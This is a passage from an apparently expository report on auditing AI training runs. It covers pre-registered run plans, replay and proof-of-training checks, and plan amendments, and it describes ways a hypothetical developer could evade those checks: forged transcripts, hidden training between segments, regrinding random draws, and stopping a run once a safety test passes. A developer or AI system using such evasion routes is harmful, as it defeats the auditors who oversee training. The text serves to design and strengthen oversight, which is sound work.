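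The scope of the law matters too. In *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, researchers found 1,468 trials with no results on the register long after completion, about 90% of those they checked. Only four of the 1,468 fell under the US law as the researchers then applied it. The universities may have published some of the missing results in journals. Still, when no law required them to post results on the register, they usually didn't. If a rule covered only AI runs above a certain size, many smaller runs would probably go unreported too.

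### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Trial sponsors and AI developers both benefit from choosing what to report after seeing the results. Experience with clinical trial registration suggests that if AI developers file plans but nobody is responsible for comparing them with the results, many discrepancies will go uncorrected.

The two Oxford projects also show that the form of a plan affects how much work it takes to check. COMPare's researchers had to read papers and protocols written in prose, so they managed 67 trials. DeVito and colleagues could check thousands because the register stores dates and trial types in fixed fields. The grid of expected tests in Alder's plan could be checked in a similar way, at least for missing results. A person would still have to decide whether Alder ran a test as promised.

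Outsiders could do this work because the medical register is public. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracker from Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, was still running in November 2026 and says it exists because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. If Alder publishes only a hash of its plan, no university team can do the same. Only the official auditor would read the plan, and if that auditor were as passive as most of the journal editors, nobody else would notice. Alder's run plan already makes the checkpoint schedule public. Also publishing the names of the test suites and the reporting date would reduce this risk and reveal little to competitors.

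More people can also notice an unregistered clinical trial than an unregistered training run. An ethics committee outside the research team has to approve a trial before it starts, and the doctors, nurses and patients involved know about it. If an AI developer owns its data centre, its own staff may be the only people who know about a training run. Developers also don't need a journal to release a model, so the editors' rule of 2005, which did the most to make researchers register trials, has no direct equivalent.

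Blinding is perhaps the largest difference between clinical trials and AI training runs. In many trials, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is receiving the treatment until the end, and the sponsor can't see which outcomes are improving. A plan registered a little late was therefore probably still written before anyone knew the results. This partly excuses the late registrations among the heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed, and it makes the 21 days that US law allows for registration fairly safe.

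A developer has no such barrier. Its engineers watch the model's errors fall throughout the run and can test a checkpoint whenever they like. If Alder's run took 60 days at a steady speed and the rules allowed it 21 days to file, it could have results from three of its five checkpoints before committing to anything. Medical researchers sometimes miss even this generous deadline. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* (2026) cites figures showing that as many as 16 to 18% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 2019 and 2022 registered late. Taking each run's seed from the filing receipt would make late registration harder for AI developers.

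In other respects, AI training runs should be easier to check than clinical trials. There are thousands of trials a year but very few large training runs, so an auditor could examine every one of those runs. The companies behind them are big and well organised, like the sponsors that reported most reliably in Oxford's count. An auditor can also run a skipped test later on a saved checkpoint, whereas nobody can later take a heart patient's missed six-month blood pressure reading.

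## Checking that the run followed its plan

Once Alder has opened its run plan, the auditor can compare it with Alder's log of the run. Alder wrote both, so a match proves little. The auditor also has to find out whether training according to the plan would have produced the checkpoints in the log. Training is a calculation, so the auditor can check this by repeating part of it.

### Snapshots, transcripts and a trusted cluster

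Repeating the whole run isn't practical. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that it would take as much computing as the original, and even then the weights wouldn't match exactly. Developers would also be unwilling to hand over their data and weights.

In Shavit's proposal, the first evidence would come from snapshots that each chip saves of its share of the model's weights. The chip's built-in software would keep a hash of each snapshot. The snapshots would be taken at random moments because a developer who knew the timing in advance could swap in false weights just beforehand. Inspectors would later check a random sample of chips for tampering, read the hashes, and ask the developer for a training transcript that leads to those weights.

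Shavit assumed one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. If a company had 100,000 chips and a rule limited runs to about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching any run that reached twice the limit.

Filing a plan in advance makes it harder to write a false transcript. If the developer commits to its settings and training batches at the start, it doesn't yet know which weights the chips will record, so it can't prepare a false plan that leads to them. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, because the developer can't file that data in advance.

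Shavit proposed protecting trade secrets with a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks. The developer would report only hashes of its transcript. Later it would load the real files into the cluster, which would check them against the hashes, rerun selected stretches of training and report only whether the checks succeeded.

Shavit did not provide a reliable test for distinguishing true transcripts from false ones, and researchers had already shown that some earlier replay schemes could accept forged records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a set of tests that can add as little as 1.3% to the original run's compute. The developer has to fix the order of its data and the seed for its starting weights before training, and keep the other seeds it used. Choosing the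 data order or the starting seed afterwards would give it more freedom to construct a second transcript that fits the same final weights.

The test that needs the least computation uses a side effect of training. Just after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar texts it hasn't seen, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues found this in GPT-2, an early language model, and in the Pythia models. Among the Pythia models, the effect was clearer in one with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. An auditor can take a sample of the texts that Alder claims to have used between two checkpoints and measure how much the model's advantage on them grew. Running a model on a few texts takes far less computation than training it, so the auditor can do this for every pair of checkpoints.

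The same measurement gives a rough upper limit on how much training Alder skipped. The auditor first measures the change on texts that were never in the training data and finds the level that the lowest 10% of them fall below. Very few of the texts Alder trained on should fall below that level, but about 10% of any it skipped should. So if 3% of the claimed texts fall below it, Alder skipped at most about 30% of them, since 10% of 30% is 3%.

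This test is better at finding skipped texts than added ones. In an experiment by Liu and Sharma, it did not reliably detect extra data that a trainer had added. Alder has more reason to hide added texts than skipped ones, such as a collection of hacking guides that its plan doesn't mention. Choi and colleagues describe their methods as "not provably robust" and use retraining to settle doubtful cases.

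### Replaying part of a run

Most of the newer systems rely on a replay check. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues designed for SciCheck, it goes as follows:

1. The developer divides the run into segments of equal length, for example 50 training steps each.
2. For each segment, it saves the weights and optimizer's state at the start, the list of batches used, and the weights at the end.
3. It combines the hashes of these records into Merkle roots and files them.
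4. A random draw picks a few segments.
5. The developer hands over the records for those segments, and the auditor checks them against the filed roots.
6. The auditor loads the starting weights, runs the same steps on the same batches, and compares the result with the end weights that the developer committed.

The comparison uses the error

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the starting weights, w′ the end weights the developer committed, and ŵ the end weights the auditor computed. The double bars denote the distance between two sets of weights, treated as points in space. If the auditor's replay moves the weights by a distance of 100 and ends a distance of 2 from the developer's result, the error is 0.02. The segment passes if the error is below a tolerance, which the auditor sets by replaying segments of a run it knows was carried out honestly.

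If Alder never trained a segment and saved the same checkpoint as its start and end, then w′ equals w, the two distances are equal, and the error is 1.

The auditor should replay the run with the data, code and settings from the plan that Alder filed beforehand. If Alder promised to leave hacking guides out of its data but trained on them anyway, the replay would produce different final weights. The list of batches must also match the order that the plan's seed produces, or Alder could pick a convenient order afterwards.

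### How many checks are enough

The auditor can work out in advance how many segments to replay. Suppose Alder made up a share *s* of its segments. The chance that one random draw misses all of those is 1 − s. If the first draw lands on a genuine segment, one fewer genuine segment remains, so the second draw is slightly more likely to hit a made-up one. Its chance of missing is therefore at most 1 − s, and so is the chance for each later draw. For *k* draws, the chances multiply:

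chance of passing ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

To catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are made up, the auditor must check enough segments, k, that 0.9ᵏ is at most 0.05. Solving for k gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.9, or 28.4, so the auditor needs to check 29 segments. The formula doesn't depend on the run's length, so 29 checks are enough whether the run has 300 segments or 300,000.

Smaller amounts of cheating take many more checks:

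| Share of segments made up | Checks needed to catch 95% of such runs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of small neural network. A simulated cheat trained honestly for part of the run, then stopped and filled in the rest of the record. The check replayed ten segments of each run, and each cell in the last column covers 45 runs of each kind of network:

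| Share made up | Highest expected pass rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% came from the image classifier, for which 22 of the 45 cheating runs passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws landed on a made-up segment, so the replay made no mistake. The other run is more worrying because a draw did land on a bad segment, the one in which the cheat stopped training after 35 of the 50 steps. The error of 0.58 was within the auditor's tolerance of 0.65 for that network, so the segment passed. The formula assumes that the replay catches every bad segment it draws, which isn't true when the tolerance is loose.

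The formula is also of little help if Alder cheats in only a few places. Suppose Alder trained on hacking guides in ten of its run's 10,000 segments. Twenty-nine random checks would find any of the ten less than 3% of the time, yet ten segments might be enough to teach the model something Alder had promised not to teach it. An auditor could also replay the segments where a small change matters most, such as the last ones before release. It would still need the random checks, since Alder could otherwise cheat in segments it knew nobody would check.

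### The timing of the draw

Alder must not know which segments the auditor will check until it has committed to the whole run. If Alder knew earlier, it could train those segments properly and save effort on the others.

If the auditor waits until the end of the run to choose segments, the developer has to store every segment's records until then. SciCheck's design avoids this by letting the developer file one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a time, learn which of its segments the auditor wants, and delete the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that if Alder knows there will be ten draws and has seen all ten, it knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

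Ten checks at random points in a run leave, on average, the last eleventh of the run unchecked. If Alder made up the last eleventh without knowing where the checks would fall, they would catch it about 61% of the time. If Alder saw each check happen and started to cheat after the tenth, they would never catch the cheating.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing each segment independently, with a fixed small probability. Earlier draws would then give no information about later ones, and Alder could still delete records during the run. If the probability were set to give 29 checks on average, a long run with a tenth of its segments made up would pass about 5.5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for exactly 29 checks. The team didn't test this version and hasn't yet implemented filing roots on a ledger. In its experiments, software drew the segments at the start of each run. This didn't affect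 the results because the simulated cheats ignored the draws.

The random draw should also depend on something that Alder doesn't control. If it depended only on the roots that Alder filed, Alder could change an unimportant byte in its records, work out the new draw, and repeat until the draw missed every made-up segment. If each draw had a 5% chance of missing them all, Alder would need about 20 tries. *OVIG* prevents this by mixing the filed roots with a public random value that becomes available only after the filing. Alder's register could supply such a value in its receipt.

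### Joining the segments to the released model

Replaying segments isn't enough if the developer can file the records of one run and release the model from another, a weakness Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in SciCheck.

Alder could also hide training between segments. Suppose segment 500 ends with one set of weights, Alder trains on hacking guides for an hour, and segment 501 starts from the result. Both segments would replay correctly because the hidden training isn't part of either one, so checking more random segments wouldn't help.

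*OVIG* removes the gap by using a single list of checkpoints. The end of segment 500 and the start of segment 501 are the same entry, so Alder can't file two different sets of weights for them. The first entry must match the starting model specified in the plan, and the last must match the model the trainer delivers. If the plan allows the trainer to change only some of the weights, the rest must be identical in the starting and final models.

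The auditor can check the first and last entries on the list for every run, whichever segments the draw picks. With both ends checked, if Alder trains in secret for an hour, the effect has to appear within some segment. Replaying that segment would show an unexplained jump, but the auditor would see it only if the draw picked that segment.

### Why two honest computers disagree

An honest replay often gives slightly different weights from the original run, so it can fail the simplest check, which is comparing hashes of the two sets of weights.

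The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. A computer that keeps only three digits can get either 100 or 101 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem, and training involves an enormous number of such sums.

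A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip most developers use for training, splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that GPU types differ in the number and size of their computing units, so they split the work differently and add the numbers in a different order. Delays in reading from memory can also change the order.

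One team trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters on three types of NVIDIA GPU. It used the same software version and random seed for all three, and switched on the settings meant to make results repeatable. The three models classified between 89.9% and 90.7% of test images correctly, but they gave different predictions for some images. An auditor who compared only the weights couldn't tell whether a difference came from the hardware or from cheating.

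One solution is to force the trainer and the auditor to round the same way. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each intermediate result to 32 bits. This removes most differences, since they are much smaller than the rounding step. But if two GPUs produce values just above and just below a rounding boundary, one rounds up and the other down. The trainer records which way it rounded in the close cases, and the auditor copies those choices.

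With this method, the auditor got exactly the same weights as the trainer for every pairing of the three GPU types, both for the image classifier and for GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The auditor had to copy only about 20 to 25 of the recorded roundings per step, a tiny fraction of the total. The rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, while saving the model's weights and related data would have taken 2.78 gigabytes.

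If rerunning the training gives exactly the same results, two parties who disagree about a run can easily find where their versions diverge. Each party hashes its checkpoints into a Merkle tree, and they compare roots. If the roots differ, they compare the two halves of the tree, then split the first half that differs and compare again, until they reach the first checkpoint at which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten rounds. A judge then only has to rerun the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

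In an unoptimised prototype, training with this scheme took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's rerun took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training. The auditor also has to repeat the entire run, which is unrealistic for the largest models. Srivastava and colleagues left for future work the case where training is spread over many machines, as it is at every frontier developer.

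The alternative is to accept small differences, as SciCheck does, but it is hard to choose how small. For SciCheck's image classifiers, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across experiments because the auditor's own replays varied so much. At 0.84, a segment could pass even if the developer had done only about a fifth of its training.

In *OVIG*, the auditor computes the next adjustment to each weight twice at the end of a segment, once from its own replayed weights and once from the developer's. It then sorts the differences by size and compares the whole range with limits taken from honest replays on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. A dishonest developer would find this check harder to pass than a limit on one overall distance, which can be small even if a few weights are badly wrong.

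These limits rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps in the team's main tests. But an audit involves many checks, and if each of 29 had a 0.433% chance of a false alarm, about 12% of honest runs would fail at least one. *OVIG* triples the limits before using them. An auditor of Alder's run could also replay a failed segment on a second machine before accusing anyone.

### What the checks cost

SciCheck takes more computation than retraining the model, because the verifier has to train a full model of its own for comparison. Nguyen and colleagues measured the total at 1.5 to 2.3 times that of one retraining. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

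The verifier also uses its own run for a second test, which compares statistics from each training step with those of an honest run. This test can detect some kinds of tampering. For example, if a cheating developer reverses the direction of 10% of the adjustments at random, the share of consistent signal in each step falls to (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 64%, of its honest value. But the test can't detect a made-up stretch of training if the developer fills it with statistics copied from real training. The developer supplies the statistics, so it could even copy the whole set from an honest run.

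The replay check alone did as well as the two tests together, and slightly better on the image classifiers. It accepted no run with reversed adjustments or deliberately corrupted data. Both kinds of cheating affect every step, so any segment would have exposed them. The full system rejected 4.4% of honestly trained image classifiers and no honestly trained networks of the other two kinds.

An auditor of a frontier run could therefore skip the statistical test and most of the work it requires. The auditor would still need an honest run to set the tolerance, though not necessarily a long one. *OVIG* sets its limits from roughly the first 100 steps, where differences between honest runs tend to be largest, and reuses them for the rest of the run.

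*OVIG* is meant for fine-tuning, in which a contractor adapts an existing model. The team tested it on language and image models. The largest was Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, and in one test the contractor trained about a billion of these. The checks added 14.3% to the job's computing. None of the five kinds of cheating the team tried succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them while trying to change particular answers.

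These results cover only cheating that affects the next adjustment to the weights, and *OVIG* excludes attacks on the optimizer's state. A committee does the replays, and most of its members have to be honest. The committee also needs to see the training data, so a frontier developer would have to combine *OVIG* with something like Shavit's trusted cluster.

Liu and Sharma's checking program, Training Witnesses, runs on the developer's own computers. It records a fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data at every step, and replays about 1% of the steps during the run. It writes the results to a signed chain, which an auditor can check without training anything. The auditor can also ask whether a particular text was in the training data, which would help test a promise to leave out hacking guides.

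Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, using one or two GPUs. In their main tests on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The chance that cheating goes undetected depends on the number of altered steps. If 1% of steps are replayed, 100 altered steps would go undetected about 37% of the time, and 300 about 5%. In a run of 100,000 steps, 300 steps are 0.3% of the total, so replaying 1% of steps catches much smaller amounts of cheating than 29 checks would.

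But the developer fully controls the computer that checks it. Liu and Sharma therefore assume that the developer can't imitate or alter one small program, which signs the records and which they deliberately made hard to read. They call this an engineering assumption. It may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, where cheating brings only a little prestige, but a frontier developer has far more money and skilled engineers and could gain much more by breaking the program. Liu and Sharma's formal proof relies on a cryptographic method that doesn't need a hidden program, but they chose the hidden program because it is faster.

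Replay on a separate cluster doesn't require this trust, but it needs many more checkpoints than testing does. Alder's run plan schedules checkpoints each time the operation count doubles, so replaying the last segment alone would take half as much computing as the whole run. Short segments are cheaper to replay but take more storage. For a 405-billion-parameter model, with 810 gigabytes of weights per checkpoint and 29 checks, the choice looks like this:

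| Segments in the run | Storage for weights | Share of the run replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 terabytes | 29% |
| 1,000 | 810 terabytes | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 8,100 terabytes | 0.29% |

The optimizer's state usually holds two more numbers for each weight, so the real storage would be at least three times as large. The trusted cluster also has to be big enough. If Alder trained on 100,000 chips for 60 days, replaying 2.9% of the run would take a cluster of 1,000 similar chips 174 days. Replaying 0.29% would take about 17 days. If the cluster used a different type of chip, the rounding differences would be larger.

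The systems that researchers have built so far are all far smaller than a frontier run:

| Source | Largest model tested | Extra cost | What the auditor relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 retrainings | The auditor's own honest run |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus a full rerun | At least one honest auditor with full access |
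| *OVIG* | About 4 billion parameters, up to 1 billion of them trained | 14.3% more computing | An honest majority on the committee |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A program that the developer can't alter |

### Proving a step without revealing it

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The design would need neither a trusted cluster nor a hidden program.

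During training, the developer's chips would hash selected intermediate results at every step and add the hashes to a public chain. The auditor's own device would record hashes of the traffic on the network cables between the developer's machines. After signing the end of the chain, the auditor would pick a training step and some random entries in one of the recorded results. The developer would recompute that step on its own chips and generate a proof that the sampled numbers match the committed hashes, the network record and the plan. The auditor would check this proof, which is about 200 kilobytes, without seeing the weights or the data.

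The number of entries to sample comes from the same formula as the replay check. If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, the probability that 4,605 randomly chosen entries include none of the wrong ones is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰.

The network record is the only evidence that doesn't come from the developer. Without it, Alder could file a consistent set of hashes for calculations that its cluster never ran. However, the auditor's device can't see traffic between chips inside the same machine, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still have to work out how to match the traffic on the cables to the numbers in the calculation.

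They estimate that the design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Baker and colleagues had reported that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The new estimate is much lower mainly because the proof program only checks samples of a calculation that ordinary chips have already done.

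Most of the remaining overhead comes from making the chips give identical results each time. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2%. The slowdown may be much larger for the largest models, which developers often split so that several chips share the work on each layer. With this setup, the available settings for repeatable results reduce the speed of communication between chips by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing new software for this setup, but their 2 to 10% estimate assumes a simpler one.

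The design exists only on paper. The team sees a particular risk in proving the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight. Earlier zero-knowledge systems have done this for models with millions of parameters, but they first convert the numbers to a simpler format, so they check a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. They are also slow; Srivastava and colleagues cite one that took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images. If the new approach can't handle the backward pass at a useful scale, the team would have to rethink the protocol.

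The design also leaves out two kinds of training that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say are increasingly important at the frontier. One is the training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion at a time.

The second is reinforcement learning, which is also hard to replay. The model writes answers during the run and then trains on them. If a rounding difference changes one word in an answer, the rest may change too, and the auditor's replay will soon be training on different text. Alder could save the original answers so that the auditor can reuse them. The auditor would then have to check separately that the model wrote those answers and that Alder didn't pick them from a larger set.

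## Changing a committed plan during a run

To run a replay check, an auditor needs the settings used at each step, and the filed plan contains them only if the developer followed it. Published accounts of training runs show that developers often change their settings midway, usually for good reasons. If every change counted as a breach, almost every long run would be in breach, and the auditor would learn nothing from the label.

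### Why runs depart from their plans

Large runs break down often. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 GPUs. According to *OPT* (2022), hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and probably more than 70 automatic ones. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) counts more than 40 interruptions in two weeks of Meta's records.

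Meta's later Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, nearly eight a day, and Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If Alder's 100,000 chips failed at the same rate per chip, it would have about 47 unexpected interruptions a day and more than 2,800 in a 60-day run.

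Hardware and engineering problems also interrupt smaller projects. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs that had hardware problems almost every week, with spare machines kept ready to swap in. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run that engineering problems split into seven segments.

Most restarts don't require any change to the plan. If the software loads the latest checkpoint and continues with the next batch in the planned order, the model should end up about where it would have been anyway. Some hardware problems do change the training, though. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, lost one of its four groups of chips while training a 32-billion-parameter model. It cut the batch from 8,192 text sequences to 7,680, which divides evenly among the three remaining groups, and went back to 8,192 about 2,500 steps later when it moved to other chips.

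Engineers also rewrite the training code to make it faster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that correcting a mismatch between two number formats made training 13.7% faster for Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. Such a correction may be harmless or even overdue, but it breaks a plan that contains a hash of the code, because the hash no longer matches.

Instability is another common cause of mid-run changes. In a loss spike, the model's training error (the loss) suddenly jumps. It usually falls back within a few steps, but sometimes it stays high or keeps rising. When this happened to OPT-175B, Meta went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. It also lowered the gradient clipping threshold, which caps the correction any one batch can cause, from 1.0 to 0.3.

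Developers change the data too, because new datasets appear or old ones run out. Marin's account of its earlier 8-billion-parameter model divides the run into five phases, which "were not planned in advance". The team started to run low on its first dataset after about 3.7 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), mixed in better data and began to wind down the run. When it found that it had more time, it raised the learning rate again and switched to a newer dataset for another six trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to training small language models, recommends watching test scores during a run and changing the data when one stalls, for example by adding better mathematical text if mathematics scores stop improving.

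The same guide favours a learning-rate schedule that lets a team extend a run without restarting it, so developers also expect run length to change. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run shows why a plan should measure length in tokens or operations. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the end date for the first long phase of training. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the phase ended on 5 November, after the planned 18 trillion tokens. The date was wrong by almost four weeks, but a checkpoint schedule based on tokens would not have needed to change.

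The fifth cause of mid-run changes is the discovery that the model can do something dangerous, which may lead the developer to pause, filter the data or add tests. This cause matters most for safety and has the least public evidence. Open projects mostly write about hardware, data and loss, and their models have generally been too far behind the frontier for such a discovery to be likely.

| Cause | Recorded example | What it usually does to the plan |
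|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | Llama 3, 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | Nothing, if the run resumes from the latest checkpoint |
| Instability | OPT-175B, lower learning rate and tighter clipping | Changes settings, and sometimes repeats steps |
| New data | Marin 8B, new dataset after about 4.8 trillion tokens | Changes the dataset's Merkle root |
| Change of length | Marin 8B, extended when the team had more time | Changes the compute budget and the list of tests due |
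| Newly found risk | Little public evidence | May change anything, at short notice |

Marin comes closest to committing in public. For the 535-billion-parameter run, it published the architecture, data and predicted loss on GitHub. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says that an earlier run ended within 1% of the loss the team had registered beforehand. But Open Athena also said the team would keep improving the 535-billion-parameter model as it trained, and called its prediction a lower bound on performance. That is honest, but outsiders still can't know which changes to expect. Dial's chart of the loss marks five changes without showing which were scheduled and which were improvised. They are a new method of communication between chips, two changes to the data mix, and two increases in the length of text the model reads at once.

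### One loss spike and three ways to respond

Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had many loss spikes, and the team tried more drastic fixes as earlier ones failed. The team worked in the open but didn't file a sealed plan. If it had, it would have needed all three ways of changing a plan: applying a range or rule already in it, amending it, and filing a new one.

The loss spikes in Marin's run looked tolerable for about 70,000 steps because the loss recovered quickly. The team still wanted to prevent them, and at around step 56,400 it lowered the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2. A plan could have allowed this change by giving a range for the limit instead of one exact value, and the team would only have had to log it. The range would have to be wide enough, though, since one based on OPT-175B's change from 1.0 to 0.3 would have excluded Marin's 0.2.

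A plan can also contain if-then rules. *FAER* (2026), a small study of training on stored examples, registered a rule to stop a run if the loss on a fixed set of test items rose more than 0.05 above its starting value at two checks in a row. Requiring two checks keeps one noisy reading from ending a run. The study then ran three pilots with different learning rates. In all three, the loss rose from 2.29 to between 2.43 and 2.72 by step 32, and the rule ended the run there. The pilots did not show whether the stored examples, the way of selecting them or the training settings caused the rise.

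Alder could write a similar rule for loss spikes, based on what Meta did with OPT-175B:

> If the loss stays more than 0.05 above its level before the spike for two checks in a row, return to the last checkpoint before the spike, halve the learning rate and continue. Use this rule at most three times.

The auditor can use the logged loss to check that the condition held, and can replay the steps that followed. The limit of three returns to an earlier checkpoint matters because each one gives Alder another attempt at the same stretch of training. Without a limit, Alder could trigger the rule whenever it disliked how the model was turning out.

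When tighter clipping didn't stop the spikes, Marin added a filter at step 72,233. The filter kept a running average of the size of recent adjustments to the weights, and cut back any adjustment more than two standard deviations above that average. A range can't cover this, because the filter didn't exist when the run began. It calls for an amendment, which should state what changes, from which step, why, and which results the team had seen when it decided. Alder could commit to its amendment with

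c₁ = H(a ‖ c₀ ‖ H(wₜ) ‖ r)

Here a is the text of the amendment, c₀ is the commitment to the original plan, H(wₜ) is the hash of the checkpoint at which the change takes effect, and r is a new salt. Including c₀ ties the amendment to one plan. The next amendment would include c₁, so Alder couldn't insert another amendment between the two later. The auditor uses the checkpoint's hash to find where to switch to the new settings in a replay.

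Alder could still train past that checkpoint with the new settings and see how the model did before filing the amendment. The seed for the order of the remaining batches should therefore come from the amendment's receipt. With that seed, Alder could rehearse this way to decide whether to file, but it couldn't present the rehearsal as the official run.

An amendment also lets an auditor detect unintended departures from the plan. Marin's team accidentally switched the new filter off between about step 74,000 and step 80,000, and thinks this may have made the instability worse. Those 6,000 steps are 7.5% of the first 80,000, so an auditor who replayed 29 random segments from that range would have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.925²⁹) of picking at least one from the gap. Replaying that segment with the filter on would show a mismatch if the filter would have changed any step in it. Marin disclosed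 its own mistake, but a less open developer might never have noticed or mentioned it.

At step 80,000 the spikes became unavoidable, and the loss no longer returned to its old level. The team rebuilt the optimizer's state and then switched to a different optimizer, but each change steadied the training only briefly. Finally, the team added QK-Norm, which keeps certain numbers inside the model from growing too large, to the model's architecture. Training continued from the weights at step 80,000, and the spikes stopped. The model caught up after about 6.5 billion tokens according to Marin's account from around that time, or about 10 billion according to the later retrospective. The difference is unimportant here, but committing a figure at the time would have settled it.

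A change this large calls for a new plan. Alder should have to file one when it changes the model's layers, the kind of training, or the compute ceiling. The new plan, like any plan for a run that continues from an existing model, would name its starting checkpoint, here the one at step 80,000, and carry over the count of operations already used. The register would keep the old plan and mark it as replaced. The failed rescue attempts started from the same checkpoint, so each would need at least the brief entry that the register requires for small experiments.

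The Marin team changed its plan again, this time because of a test result. From step 160,000 it trained for 32,000 steps on a mix with more high-quality data. The model did well on most tests but scored about 22 percentage points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The team traced this to test questions that had got into the training data, and also found a weakness in its method of shuffling the data. It went back to step 160,000, corrected both problems and repeated the 32,000 steps, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

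A developer that simply disliked a score could also go back, retrain, and keep the better model. Marin published the results of both versions and the reason for discarding one, so readers can judge the decision. Under a committed plan, the abandoned version would stay on the register, its tests would stay in the grid, and its computing would count towards the ceiling. Marin's stated total of about 6.4 trillion tokens leaves out the 1.07 trillion used on the abandoned version, which would raise the total by 17%.

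### Amending a plan after seeing results

Developers can't always file an amendment before they see the results it could affect, because their engineers see the loss at every step and may be amending the plan in response to a loss spike. A rule requiring them to file first would be simple, and investigators in a blinded clinical trial could often follow it.

The rule can still bar retroactive changes. An amendment filed at step 80,000 can alter the training from then on, but Alder must still run the original plan's tests on earlier checkpoints. This stops Alder from excusing a bad result it already has, but Alder can still use the loss to predict later results. If the loss is falling faster than expected, the model is probably more capable than expected, and Alder might want to weaken a test before the next checkpoint.

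Filing a predicted loss curve with the plan would help an auditor check later amendments. Hall's figure of 1% suggests that a team with good small-scale experiments can predict the final loss closely. If Alder says it amended its plan because of instability, the auditor can compare the logged loss with the prediction to see whether anything unusual happened. The auditor can also measure the loss again on saved checkpoints, in case Alder faked a spike in the log. An amendment to the safety tests without such an event would deserve more suspicion.

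Alder could greatly raise a model's chance of passing by changing the length of a run, even if every amendment were dated and true. Take again the model with a true hacking score of 55% and a threshold of 50%, and suppose that each of the last five checkpoints is tested on 100 new questions. If Alder has to judge the model on the last checkpoint, the model has a 16% chance of passing by luck. If Alder can file an amendment ending the run as soon as a checkpoint passes, the model has five chances, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.841⁵, or 58%.

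Safety test results are easier to keep from the training team than the loss is, because an outside tester can hold them. The tester would run the hacking exercises on each scheduled checkpoint and file a salted hash of the score. If the score crossed the threshold, the tester would tell Alder at once, because Alder would need to tighten its security. Otherwise, the tester would keep the score sealed until the run ended, so Alder could amend its data or learning rate during the run without knowing whether the last hacking score was 12% or 48%.

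This arrangement leaks a little information, because Alder can infer from the tester's silence that the score was below the threshold. More seriously, Alder has the weights and can write its own hacking exercises. If it tests the checkpoint privately, it will have a fair idea of the sealed score, and the tester may never find out. Sealing therefore works best against staff who mean well but lean towards whatever makes the numbers look better. Against a developer willing to cheat, it has to be combined with a limit on what an amendment can do.

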